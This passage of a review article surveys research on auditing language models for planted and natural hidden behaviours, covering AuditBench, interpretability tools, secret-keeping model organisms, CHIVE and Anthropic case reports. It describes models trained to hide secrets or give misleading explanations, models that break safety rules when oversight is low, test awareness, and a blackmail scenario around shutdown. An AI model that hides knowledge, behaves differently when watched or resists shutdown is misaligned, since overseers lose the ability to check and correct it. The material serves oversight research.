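or 1.6 percentage points. But runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. With chat alone, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but rarely found the selective flattery.

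Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent runs the data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $m$ is the number of runs on each behaviour (64), and $\rho$ measures how similar those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 896 runs would give only as much precision as about 28 independent runs, and the standard error would be 9 points instead of 1.6.

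Uplift is easier to estimate because the agent faces the same behaviours with and without the tool, so some of the difference in difficulty cancels out. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation in uplift between behaviours, which can be large. Petri's summaries raised success on the model that defers to users from 17 of 64 runs to 41, a gain of 38 percentage points, but lowered success on the animal-welfare behaviour from 60 runs to 37, a loss of 36 points.

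If a tool's uplift has a standard deviation of 25 points across behaviours, the standard error of its average over 14 behaviours is $25/\sqrt{14}$, or 6.7 points. This is also the white-box tools' average gain on the easiest models. Under this assumption, a gain of that size from a single tool could easily disappear with a different set of 14 behaviours, and running the agent more often on the same ones wouldn't resolve that uncertainty. The 22.5-point gain from scaffolded text completion is much less likely to be due to the choice of behaviours.

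### False alarms

An AuditBench run can succeed even if nine of the agent's ten guesses are wrong. An agent that included "flatters users" in every list of guesses would be right about the flattery models without having detected anything in them. A developer who received a list of ten guesses would have to investigate all ten, though at most a few would be correct. Some guesses counted as wrong may be true, since the researchers didn't remove quirks that Llama already had.

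Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would accuse a model without one. The human auditors in the sandbagging game accused benign models with high confidence, and AuditBench's agent may have the same weakness. In a blind test at Anthropic, a human auditor working with an automated agent had to identify the saboteurs among five models, two of which were benign controls. However, the saboteurs did not try to hide, so this was a test of basic competence.

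### The tool-to-agent gap

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool in two simpler ways. They gave its output to a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour and asked whether the output was strong evidence of that behaviour. They also asked a model that had not been told the behaviour to guess it from the output alone. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the investigator agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

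Agents often fail to use a tool that works. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. The agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version found reliably. Agents with prefilling tended to write openings that the target would probably have produced anyway, which defeats the purpose. The scaffolded versions give no additional access to the target. They score higher because a helper model writes many varied inputs, which the agent could have written itself.

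A tool can also draw the agent away from methods that work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Agents with chat alone almost never raised these ideas. Petri's standard scenarios largely concern high-stakes sabotage, so its summaries are a poor guide to a model that invents citations.

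The third explanation is that the agents struggled to form the right hypothesis, as with the hard-coded test results described earlier. Another target's planted behaviour was to become peppier as the conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this growing enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers packaged their white-box tools. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools accepted no input and returned the same kind of report on 50 fixed prompts, so the agent could not choose which activations to examine. An agent that began to suspect a bias about regulation could question the target about it, but could not look at the activations behind the answer. The scaffolded black-box tools accepted a hint about what to try, so AuditBench compares adaptable black-box tools with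 mostly fixed white-box ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents become more capable. Their results come from one investigator model, and they think better elicitation would improve its scores.

### Natural-language autoencoders without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let their agent choose where to apply the tool. The target was the model from Anthropic's auditing game with human players, and the investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the published game. They trained a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that excluded the invented documents. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the target knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

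In its announcement, Anthropic reports that agents without access to the target's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the natural-language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent made a request that brought out a quirk, such as asking for a recipe. It then applied that autoencoder to the reply and found a description of the chocolate in it as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition.

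Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often found those documents almost immediately, and the natural-language autoencoder did not help them further. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse. They seemed to assume that a flaw must have come from later training, so they mostly looked there. The autoencoder helped these agents connect a quirk to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

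Some design choices probably favoured the tool. The autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so some of its output could have come from its own knowledge of the invented Oxford study rather than from the activation. This matters little to a developer, who can copy the model under investigation, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the tool reads activations accurately. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

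The third choice concerned grading. The researchers found that Anthropic's earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to credit it. They then adjusted the grader until it agreed with their verdicts on 22 reports. The correction seems reasonable, but it favours the kind of tool they were testing. This result is similar to the earlier 13%, but the two can't be meaningfully compared because the grader, the investigator model and its software all differ from those of 2025.

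### When the model can explain itself

An interpretability tool can seem useful only because researchers didn't question the model well. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark built to control for it. The team trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by applying a hidden rule to ten named pieces of information. In one scenario, a model might violate a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70.

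A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and a third learned to give confident explanations based on entirely different information from what they had used. The rest had no training in explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict that model's decisions in 90 new cases. One language model inferred the decision rule and another applied it. This procedure was the same for every tool.

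| Information given to the agent | No trained explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation worked best. When they didn't, the only tools that reliably helped were those that used gradients to score each piece of information by its effect on the decision. Relevance patching, a refinement of this method, worked best among them. Circuit tracing, which maps the features involved in an answer and how they affect one another, gave no reliable benefit.

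Zhong and colleagues also examined what each tool's scores depended on. After allowing for which piece of information was being scored and its value, whether it was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which piece of information was being scored. That tool mostly showed that the prompt mentioned something, such as the colour of a car, which the agent could already read there.

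The paper also gives a mathematical limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new case $X$. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output adds to what the other information reveals about the decision. If the explanation already determines the decision, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. Under the formula, extra information never hurts an ideal predictor, because the predictor can ignore what it doesn't need. Real agents can't always do this, which is why a tool had negative uplift in AuditBench.

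The gains from relevance patching are modest for such a favourable setting. The team tried a simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees consistent with the ten decisions. It scored 78.5% on the models with misleading explanations, almost as much as relevance patching, without using the model's internals. However, the researchers had to give it the form of the rule, which no auditor of a real model would know. They also had Claude Code try 78 variations of the agent over about 25 hours, but this raised accuracy by only another one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

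The tools were better at showing which information mattered than at recovering the exact rule. On models with no trained explanation, agents using relevance patching scored 78% at naming the right pieces of information, compared with 62% for agents given only the ten decisions. Rules with four pieces of information can have 15 branching points, and agents rarely recovered all the thresholds. Accuracy on those rules was 61% with relevance patching and 57% without it.

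### Models that keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares black-box and white-box methods on models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as one to reply in Polish, and refuses to reveal it. A third answers as though it knows the user's gender.

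A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, received one exchange with the target and the output of one method, then guessed the secret. On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved its guesses in most settings. To find the source of the improvement, the researchers extracted the same information from the original models, which had not yet been trained on any secret. This mostly failed to help or made the guesses worse, so the useful signal came from training on the secret. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

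The researchers also tried prompts that asked for the secret directly. Prefilling worked best with these prompts. A model whose reply had to begin "My secret is:" tended to finish the sentence truthfully, and the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with the encoded instructions and with gender. White-box methods helped less, perhaps because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret. No method worked well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

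An earlier draft reported much better white-box results on the secret word. The researchers had trained those models only on conversations involving the secret, which left it in the activations even when it was irrelevant. For the final version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations. The change shows that how a model organism is built can easily affect which tool appears to work.

### Comparing the outputs of two models

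An auditor with access to a model's earlier version can also compare what the two versions write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two automatic ways to do this, both starting from the two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. The first uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies, group similar differences and summarise each group. The second runs the replies through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared.

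The researchers checked each proposed difference on 500 new prompts, measuring how often it appeared and, when it did, how often it identified the right model. The two methods did about equally well. The language model gave more general descriptions, while the autoencoder tended to pick out particular words or symbols. In one comparison, between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model described one as using more tables, and the autoencoder detected more of the characters used to draw them. A manual count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

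On a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The language model's description was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the 500 test prompts, or about 17. Only the language model detected that the trained model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed on a model with a hidden assumption that the user is female, a kind of model that Cywiński and colleagues had created. They detected real side effects of its training, such as shorter and less detailed replies, but not the assumption itself. The assumption could have affected the replies to few of the 1,000 prompts, and Kempf and colleagues found no reply that stated it. The auditor in the secret-keeping study had succeeded on this kind of model over 90% of the time with prefilling, but it only had to decide whether the user was male or female.

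Kempf and colleagues suggest that comparing activations might have revealed the assumption. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work by Julian Minder and co-authors in which an agent compared activations before and after training. That agent identified the subject of the training far more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied both kinds of comparison to three of their own retrained models, they found side effects they hadn't planted, including invented facts such as a parameter count for PRISM-4.

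### Why the studies disagree

The results for sparse autoencoders conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 investigator agent benefited from features learned from the same documents that revealed the secret. Cywiński's auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, so a few suggestive words were enough. The agents in AuditBench and in the natural-language autoencoder study had neither advantage, and autoencoders rarely helped them. The agents in *Pando* knew exactly which ten pieces of information might matter, but they had to find out which ones affected the decision, and the features mostly showed what was in the prompt.

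Prefilling worked for Cywiński and colleagues with openings they had tuned on separate test prompts. The AuditBench agent had to invent its own openings and usually chose poor ones, and its target models had been trained to resist this kind of attack. Prefilling also depends on the target continuing with something true. In *Pando*, it drew out misleading explanations as readily as truthful ones, and agents that relied on the misleading ones did slightly worse than agents with no explanation.

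AuditBench does not include gradient-based tools or natural-language autoencoders, the white-box methods that did best in the other studies, so its low scores for white-box tools apply to an older set of methods. Gradients would also be harder to use in AuditBench than in *Pando*, because an auditor in open conversation must first find a prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour. In *Pando*, every prompt contained the same ten named pieces of information to rank.

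## Planted and naturally occurring behaviour compared

Researchers planted nearly every flaw in the audits described so far. Success on these flaws matters to an auditor only if it predicts success on flaws that arise in ordinary training. The available evidence covers what planting does to a network, whether results from one planting method carry over to another, and how tools perform on odd behaviour that nobody planted.

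### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model trained on one subject shows signs of it even while reading about something else. They studied 33 model organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word, and one loved cats. The researchers ran each organism and its original version on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activation from the organism's and averaged the results:

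$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is a passage, $N$ is the number of passages and $j$ is the position. Changes that depend on the passage tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves whatever the training added to every text.

To read this average, the researchers used the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the average at the end of a prompt in which each word is repeated after an arrow, which leads the model to name what the vector represents. For most groups of organisms, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training. The researchers also steered each organism with its own average while it answered unrelated requests. The cat-loving model, whose training data consisted only of sequences of numbers, began a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with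 a "cozy cat coffee".

An investigator agent based on GPT-5 received these read-outs and could send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The figure was 82% with the read-outs and no prompts, and 39% with 50 prompts and no read-outs.

An auditor of a commercial model should not expect a gain like this. When Minder and colleagues applied the same method to ordinary chat training, they found little or no readable trace. They also compared some of the organisms with their base models, which had no chat training, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent did about as well as before, which means a small amount of training on one subject had outweighed all of the chat training in that difference.

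The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict those documents better by leaning towards cake all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they ran both versions side by side and replaced one component of the organism's activation with the original's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

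The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. Removing the model organism's shift along $\bar\delta$ should make it worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting other text. All three models tested did get worse on the training documents, and two improved on ordinary web text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much in training that replacing almost any component did some harm.

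Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the trace. Adding one web passage for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was at most 2 out of 5 in every setting. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the trace may have faded because the planted behaviour was weaker.

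### One quirk planted in many ways

A fair comparison has to hold the strength of the behaviour constant. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 models based on OLMo 2 1B or Gemma 3 1B. They planted three harmless quirks: giving false advice about baking cakes, recommending Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

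Six of the seven training methods added the quirk after a model's normal training was complete. They trained the model to imitate example conversations, trained it on synthetic documents, or used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. Each of these three approaches had two versions, one using only quirk data and the other an equal mixture of quirk and unrelated data. The seventh method, which comes closest to how a flaw might arise by accident, added the quirk to the preference data from the model's ordinary training, where it made up less than 2.5% of about 378,000 examples.

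The researchers then chose versions that showed each quirk about equally often. The OLMo models with the submarine quirk, for instance, brought up submarines in 75% to 81% of their replies on military subjects. An auditor who only chatted with these models would notice little difference between them, but the tools gave very different results. When the researchers subtracted the original model's activations and applied the logit lens at the last layer, words related to the quirk received on average 69% of the probability in the version trained only on example conversations, and 3% in the version that acquired the quirk during ordinary preference training.

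Results from activation oracles, steering and the Jacobian lens also depended heavily on the training method. No training method reliably made quirks the easiest to detect, since the ranking changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The version with the quirk in its ordinary preference data was the most consistent, with the lowest or nearly the lowest score for activation oracles and steering on every quirk. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the variation between training methods, because shuffling the order of the training data made little difference on the cake quirk, the only one tested this way.

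The choice of training data did affect how easily the same quirk could be detected. Submarine models trained on synthetic conversations were harder to read than those trained on adapted versions of existing datasets. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models on replies from a model of the other family that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in their students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the model. A student's training data contains the quirk only in its teacher's normal writing style.

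Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably have the effect that Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The two studies used different tools and mixed in different kinds of text. The later study also kept the strength of the quirk constant, so a weaker quirk could not make the mixed versions look harder to read. AuditBench's results had also varied with the training method, but such differences are hard to interpret because the models in a benchmark are rarely matched for quirk strength.

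Most of these scores also depended on comparison with the original model. Without it, the submarine model's score fell from 69% to about 0.001%.

The experiments used small models and harmless quirks, and the more realistic method changed only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect. The results don't show how well a tool would detect an accidental flaw in a large model. Success rates on planted flaws varied with the method of planting and were usually lower for the more realistic methods, so there is no single rate from which to predict performance on accidental flaws.

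Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of the original model's general abilities. Its score correlated at 0.76 with performance on a general knowledge test and at 0.61 with the quality of ordinary chat. They also used DPO to retrain 80 of the models from *Pando*, the benchmark of hidden decision rules. The released versions had lost about 14% of the original's chat score, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining repaired much of this damage, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general ability.

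This evidence is correlational and mainly concerns one tool, but it suggests that model organisms may not simply be too easy to audit. Narrow training can both add an artificial signal and damage the model. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones, which weakens the planted behaviour but keeps the model closer to normal. A commenter on *your model organisms might be fried* thinks "fried" overstates the problem, but agrees that planted quirks are more conspicuous than ideal for testing audits.

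### Finding unplanted behaviour and its causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied only naturally occurring behaviours. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected replies from an ordinary model, then changes the prompt to find out what caused them. Most of the behaviours are minor, such as a coding mistake or an odd turn in a short story. Karvonen had earlier helped to develop activation oracles, one of the tools under test.

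The prompts came mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. About 9% came from other datasets and involved tools or special instructions. For each of 4,714 prompts, the researchers drew 30 replies from the target model. Claude Opus 4.6 read all 30 together and rated how unexpected the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 5. CHIVE investigated behaviours that scored at least 3 and occurred in at least 30% of the replies. Opus also wrote a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single reply, which stayed the same throughout the investigation.

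In one conversation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum, which calculates

$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor r \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

where $r$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9. Adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma said that the function returned values from 2 to 9, as if "max" were the largest possible result. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies.

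An investigator agent then edited the prompt and drew 30 new replies after each edit. When it renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 replies. Gemma was wrong 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, but only about 10% of the time with "multiplier" and "offset". Deleting the rest of the script made almost no difference, and adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did reduced the error rate only to 73%. Gemma was evidently relying on the names instead of the arithmetic, even though it often worked through the arithmetic correctly in the same reply.

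Another judge model scored how well the experiments supported the investigator's explanation, and the researchers kept only high-scoring investigations. Many of the remaining explanations are probably still incomplete or partly wrong, so the researchers' test uses only the measured effects of the edits.

### What the predictor had to judge

Each investigation supplied up to two true claims and two false ones. A claim states that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labelled a claim true only if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false only if it had changed the rate by 15 or less. The gap between these thresholds keeps sampling noise from deciding many labels. For example, the claim about renaming the parameters of randomNum is true because the renaming changed the rate by 83 points.

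The false claims are hard to dismiss, because each describes an edit that the investigator thought worth trying. The researchers removed claims about behaviour with no clear mechanism, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. They also removed claims about edits that changed several things at once or whose effect they could not reproduce. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

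A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could not run the edit. In some conditions, it could use one interpretability tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, it chose a passage and asked a question about it. With a natural-language autoencoder, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received a description for each. A sparse autoencoder worked the same way but returned a list of labelled features for each token.

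### No uplift from three tools

The main score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results for Gemma with three predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
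| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. Karvonen and colleagues tried several changes to the setup to overturn this result, but none produced any uplift. They varied the number of tool calls allowed from two to ten and the tokens per call from 16 to 64, and the change in Opus's score stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, always within the margin of error. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. They also restored all the claims they had filtered out, switched the target to Qwen3-8B, and tested that model again with its written reasoning turned on.

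The predictor did use the tools' output. On randomNum, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor recognise that the names were misleading. In an earlier run, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered from 56% to 32% its probability that changing the default would matter. Changing it eliminated the behaviour.

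Across all the claims, the natural-language autoencoder mostly made the predictor more likely to expect no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. An auditor with this tool would reject more wrong explanations but also more correct ones.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. The researchers used a judge model to check the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims whose edits had changed the behaviour. They found the causal link stated explicitly for three of them (0.6%). Reading the description of every token in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the predictor could already get nearly all of this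 information from the conversation, and adding the hints to its judgement changed the score by only 0.001. The researchers did not repeat this analysis for the other two tools.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to read

Each of the three tools had helped in some earlier auditing game, although sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools work well on planted flaws because such flaws add something to the activations that would not normally be there. For example, if a model is hiding the word "gold", an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. Such a concept is suspicious even if the auditor doesn't know what it does.

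This strategy fails on randomNum. The words "max" and "min" are in the prompt, so even a model that answered correctly would represent them. The auditor has to find out which of the many things in the conversation led to the mistake, and a list of what the model represents is a much weaker guide to that.

CHIVE and the auditing games also differ in their tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of planting. Most of the games required investigators to discover what was wrong, while CHIVE's predictor only judges a proposed cause. Researchers could separate the two effects by running CHIVE on model organisms and asking the same kind of question about their planted behaviour. If the tools helped on the model organisms but not on ordinary models, planting would be the likely reason.

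### How far the result reaches

The predictor could read the target's activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering and copying activations between runs because both come close to making the edit whose effect the predictor is supposed to forecast. The study therefore did not test methods that intervene in a network. The highest score possible from reading activations alone is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

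Performing well on the test would have no direct use, because anyone who can send prompts to a model can run the edit. The researchers intend the test as a stand-in for questions whose answers nobody can check. Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, wrote in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that the test was fair and that the result made him think less of the tools. But he had never expected them to be most useful here, because the test includes only behaviour that prompt edits can explain.

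He gives two examples where he is more hopeful. In the first, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it has silently recognised a test. To check this from outside, researchers would need a scenario that offers the chance to kill someone and still looks real, which is very hard to write. In the second, a model might knowingly give answers whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice. In both cases, the auditor wants to know what the model recognises, and an activation might show that even if it can't show what caused a reply.

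Anthropic uses these tools in its own audits mostly to support claims about what a model knew or believed. In a post on the company's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such claims often imply a causal one. For example, the claim that a model saw its bypassing of a permission as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. The activation readers did not help answer questions of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most of the behaviours in the study were simpler than those Anthropic examines in its audits. Complex behaviours may have clearer representations, but failure on the simple cases is not encouraging.

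Another defence of the tools is that they are meant for generating hypotheses, whereas CHIVE supplies the hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues reply that choosing among hypotheses is harder than generating them. They re-examine published case studies to support their view that a leading model can usually guess roughly the right explanation of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. This reply applies only once someone has noticed the behaviour. An auditor who gets ordinary feedback from a model that flatters selectively has nothing to explain yet, and CHIVE does not test whether a tool would help at that stage.

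### Whether activations contain the causal link

One possible reason the tools identify a cause and an effect without connecting them is that activations don't contain the connection. An activation records what a network computed on one run, whereas a causal claim compares that run with another in which the prompt was different. The connection may depend on the weights, which determine how the output would change. An auditor would then need to trace the computation between one activation and the next.

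Alternatively, the activations may contain the connection but current tools may miss it, in which case better tools or better use of existing ones could solve the problem. Training does not specifically reward natural-language autoencoders or activation oracles for describing causes.

A reader of the forum post also suggested that many of these behaviours may involve little processing for a tool to detect. Qwen3-8B, asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies when it was listed first, but in only 4 when it was listed last. The model's written reasoning cited the show's popularity. If lists in the training data tend to start with the best item, the model may have learned to favour the first item without representing a reason for doing so.

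Training a tool on CHIVE's data could help decide between these explanations. The researchers have tens of thousands of claims with measured answers, so they could train an activation oracle to predict the effects of edits from the target's activations. They would also need to train a model on the same claims using only the text, since training on the claims improves predictions even without activations. If the oracle did better on behaviours that neither had seen, the activations must have held useful information that the text did not reveal. If it did no better, the result would be harder to interpret, because more data or a different design might still succeed.

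Karvonen and colleagues ran a related experiment in which models learned to predict how edits would affect their own replies. After training, Qwen3-8B did about as well as Opus did from reading the conversation. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, and Qwen on data about Llama. In both directions, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. If the causal information were easy to use, the target might have been expected to do better, because a model that rereads its own conversation recomputes much of its original processing. An earlier study by Belinda Li and co-authors did find such an advantage with the same pair of models on a narrower task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their models may still have been learning the target's general habits, which another model can learn just as well.

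Tools that use the weights would test the first explanation more directly. If gradients, for example, identified causes that activation readers missed, the missing information would probably lie in the computation rather than in any single activation. Gradient-based tools succeeded in *Pando*, which fits this account, but they may not succeed in CHIVE, where conversations can run to thousands of words and come with no list of candidate causes to rank. Gradients also approximate the effect of an edit, so even if they succeeded, an auditor might do just as well by making the edit.

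## Case reports from real models and incidents

Auditors of a real model have no known correct answer to check their findings against. They start from something odd in testing, or from an accident, and try to find the cause. Most public accounts of audits that use interpretability come from Anthropic, which publishes them in research papers, incident reports and system cards (documents released with a new model that explain how the company tested it). These accounts rarely compare the audit with one done without interpretability, so readers have to judge what interpretability added from the details of each case.

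### Whether a model knows it is in a test

According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was far better than earlier Anthropic models at detecting when it was being tested. This made its good results in safety tests harder to trust. For the model's system card, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in its activations that represented being in a test, steered against them and reran safety tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

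This evidence would have been hard to get through conversation alone, because a model that suspects it is being tested has little reason to believe a prompt that says it isn't. But the result has another possible explanation. A direction for "this is a test" may also represent general suspicion or caution, and a less cautious model might misbehave more often whether or not it recognised tests. According to Transformer, Anthropic eventually decided that the model's awareness of tests was not malicious.

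Anthropic also used natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words, on Claude Opus 4.6. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair, which gives the model material for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

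Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured how common this was across 16 evaluations. They counted a transcript as aware if any of 50 sampled tokens had a description that referred to a test. On ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those the model never said it suspected a test. A language model did the grading and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

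The researchers estimated the false alarm rate from 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company. The method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence on its own. The experiments described earlier provide stronger evidence because the measure generally rose and fell as expected.

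An auditor could also ask the model whether the conversation was a test. The researchers accept that this might work, but they prefer the autoencoder for two reasons. When the model answers a follow-up question, it can reread the whole conversation and notice clues it missed earlier, whereas the auditor wants to know what it recognised at the time. The answer also depends on the model's honesty. Neither method shows whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the steering test on Sonnet 4.5 remains useful despite its ambiguity.

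### Tracing odd replies to their causes

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The message that received a Russian reply contained the word "vodka", but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

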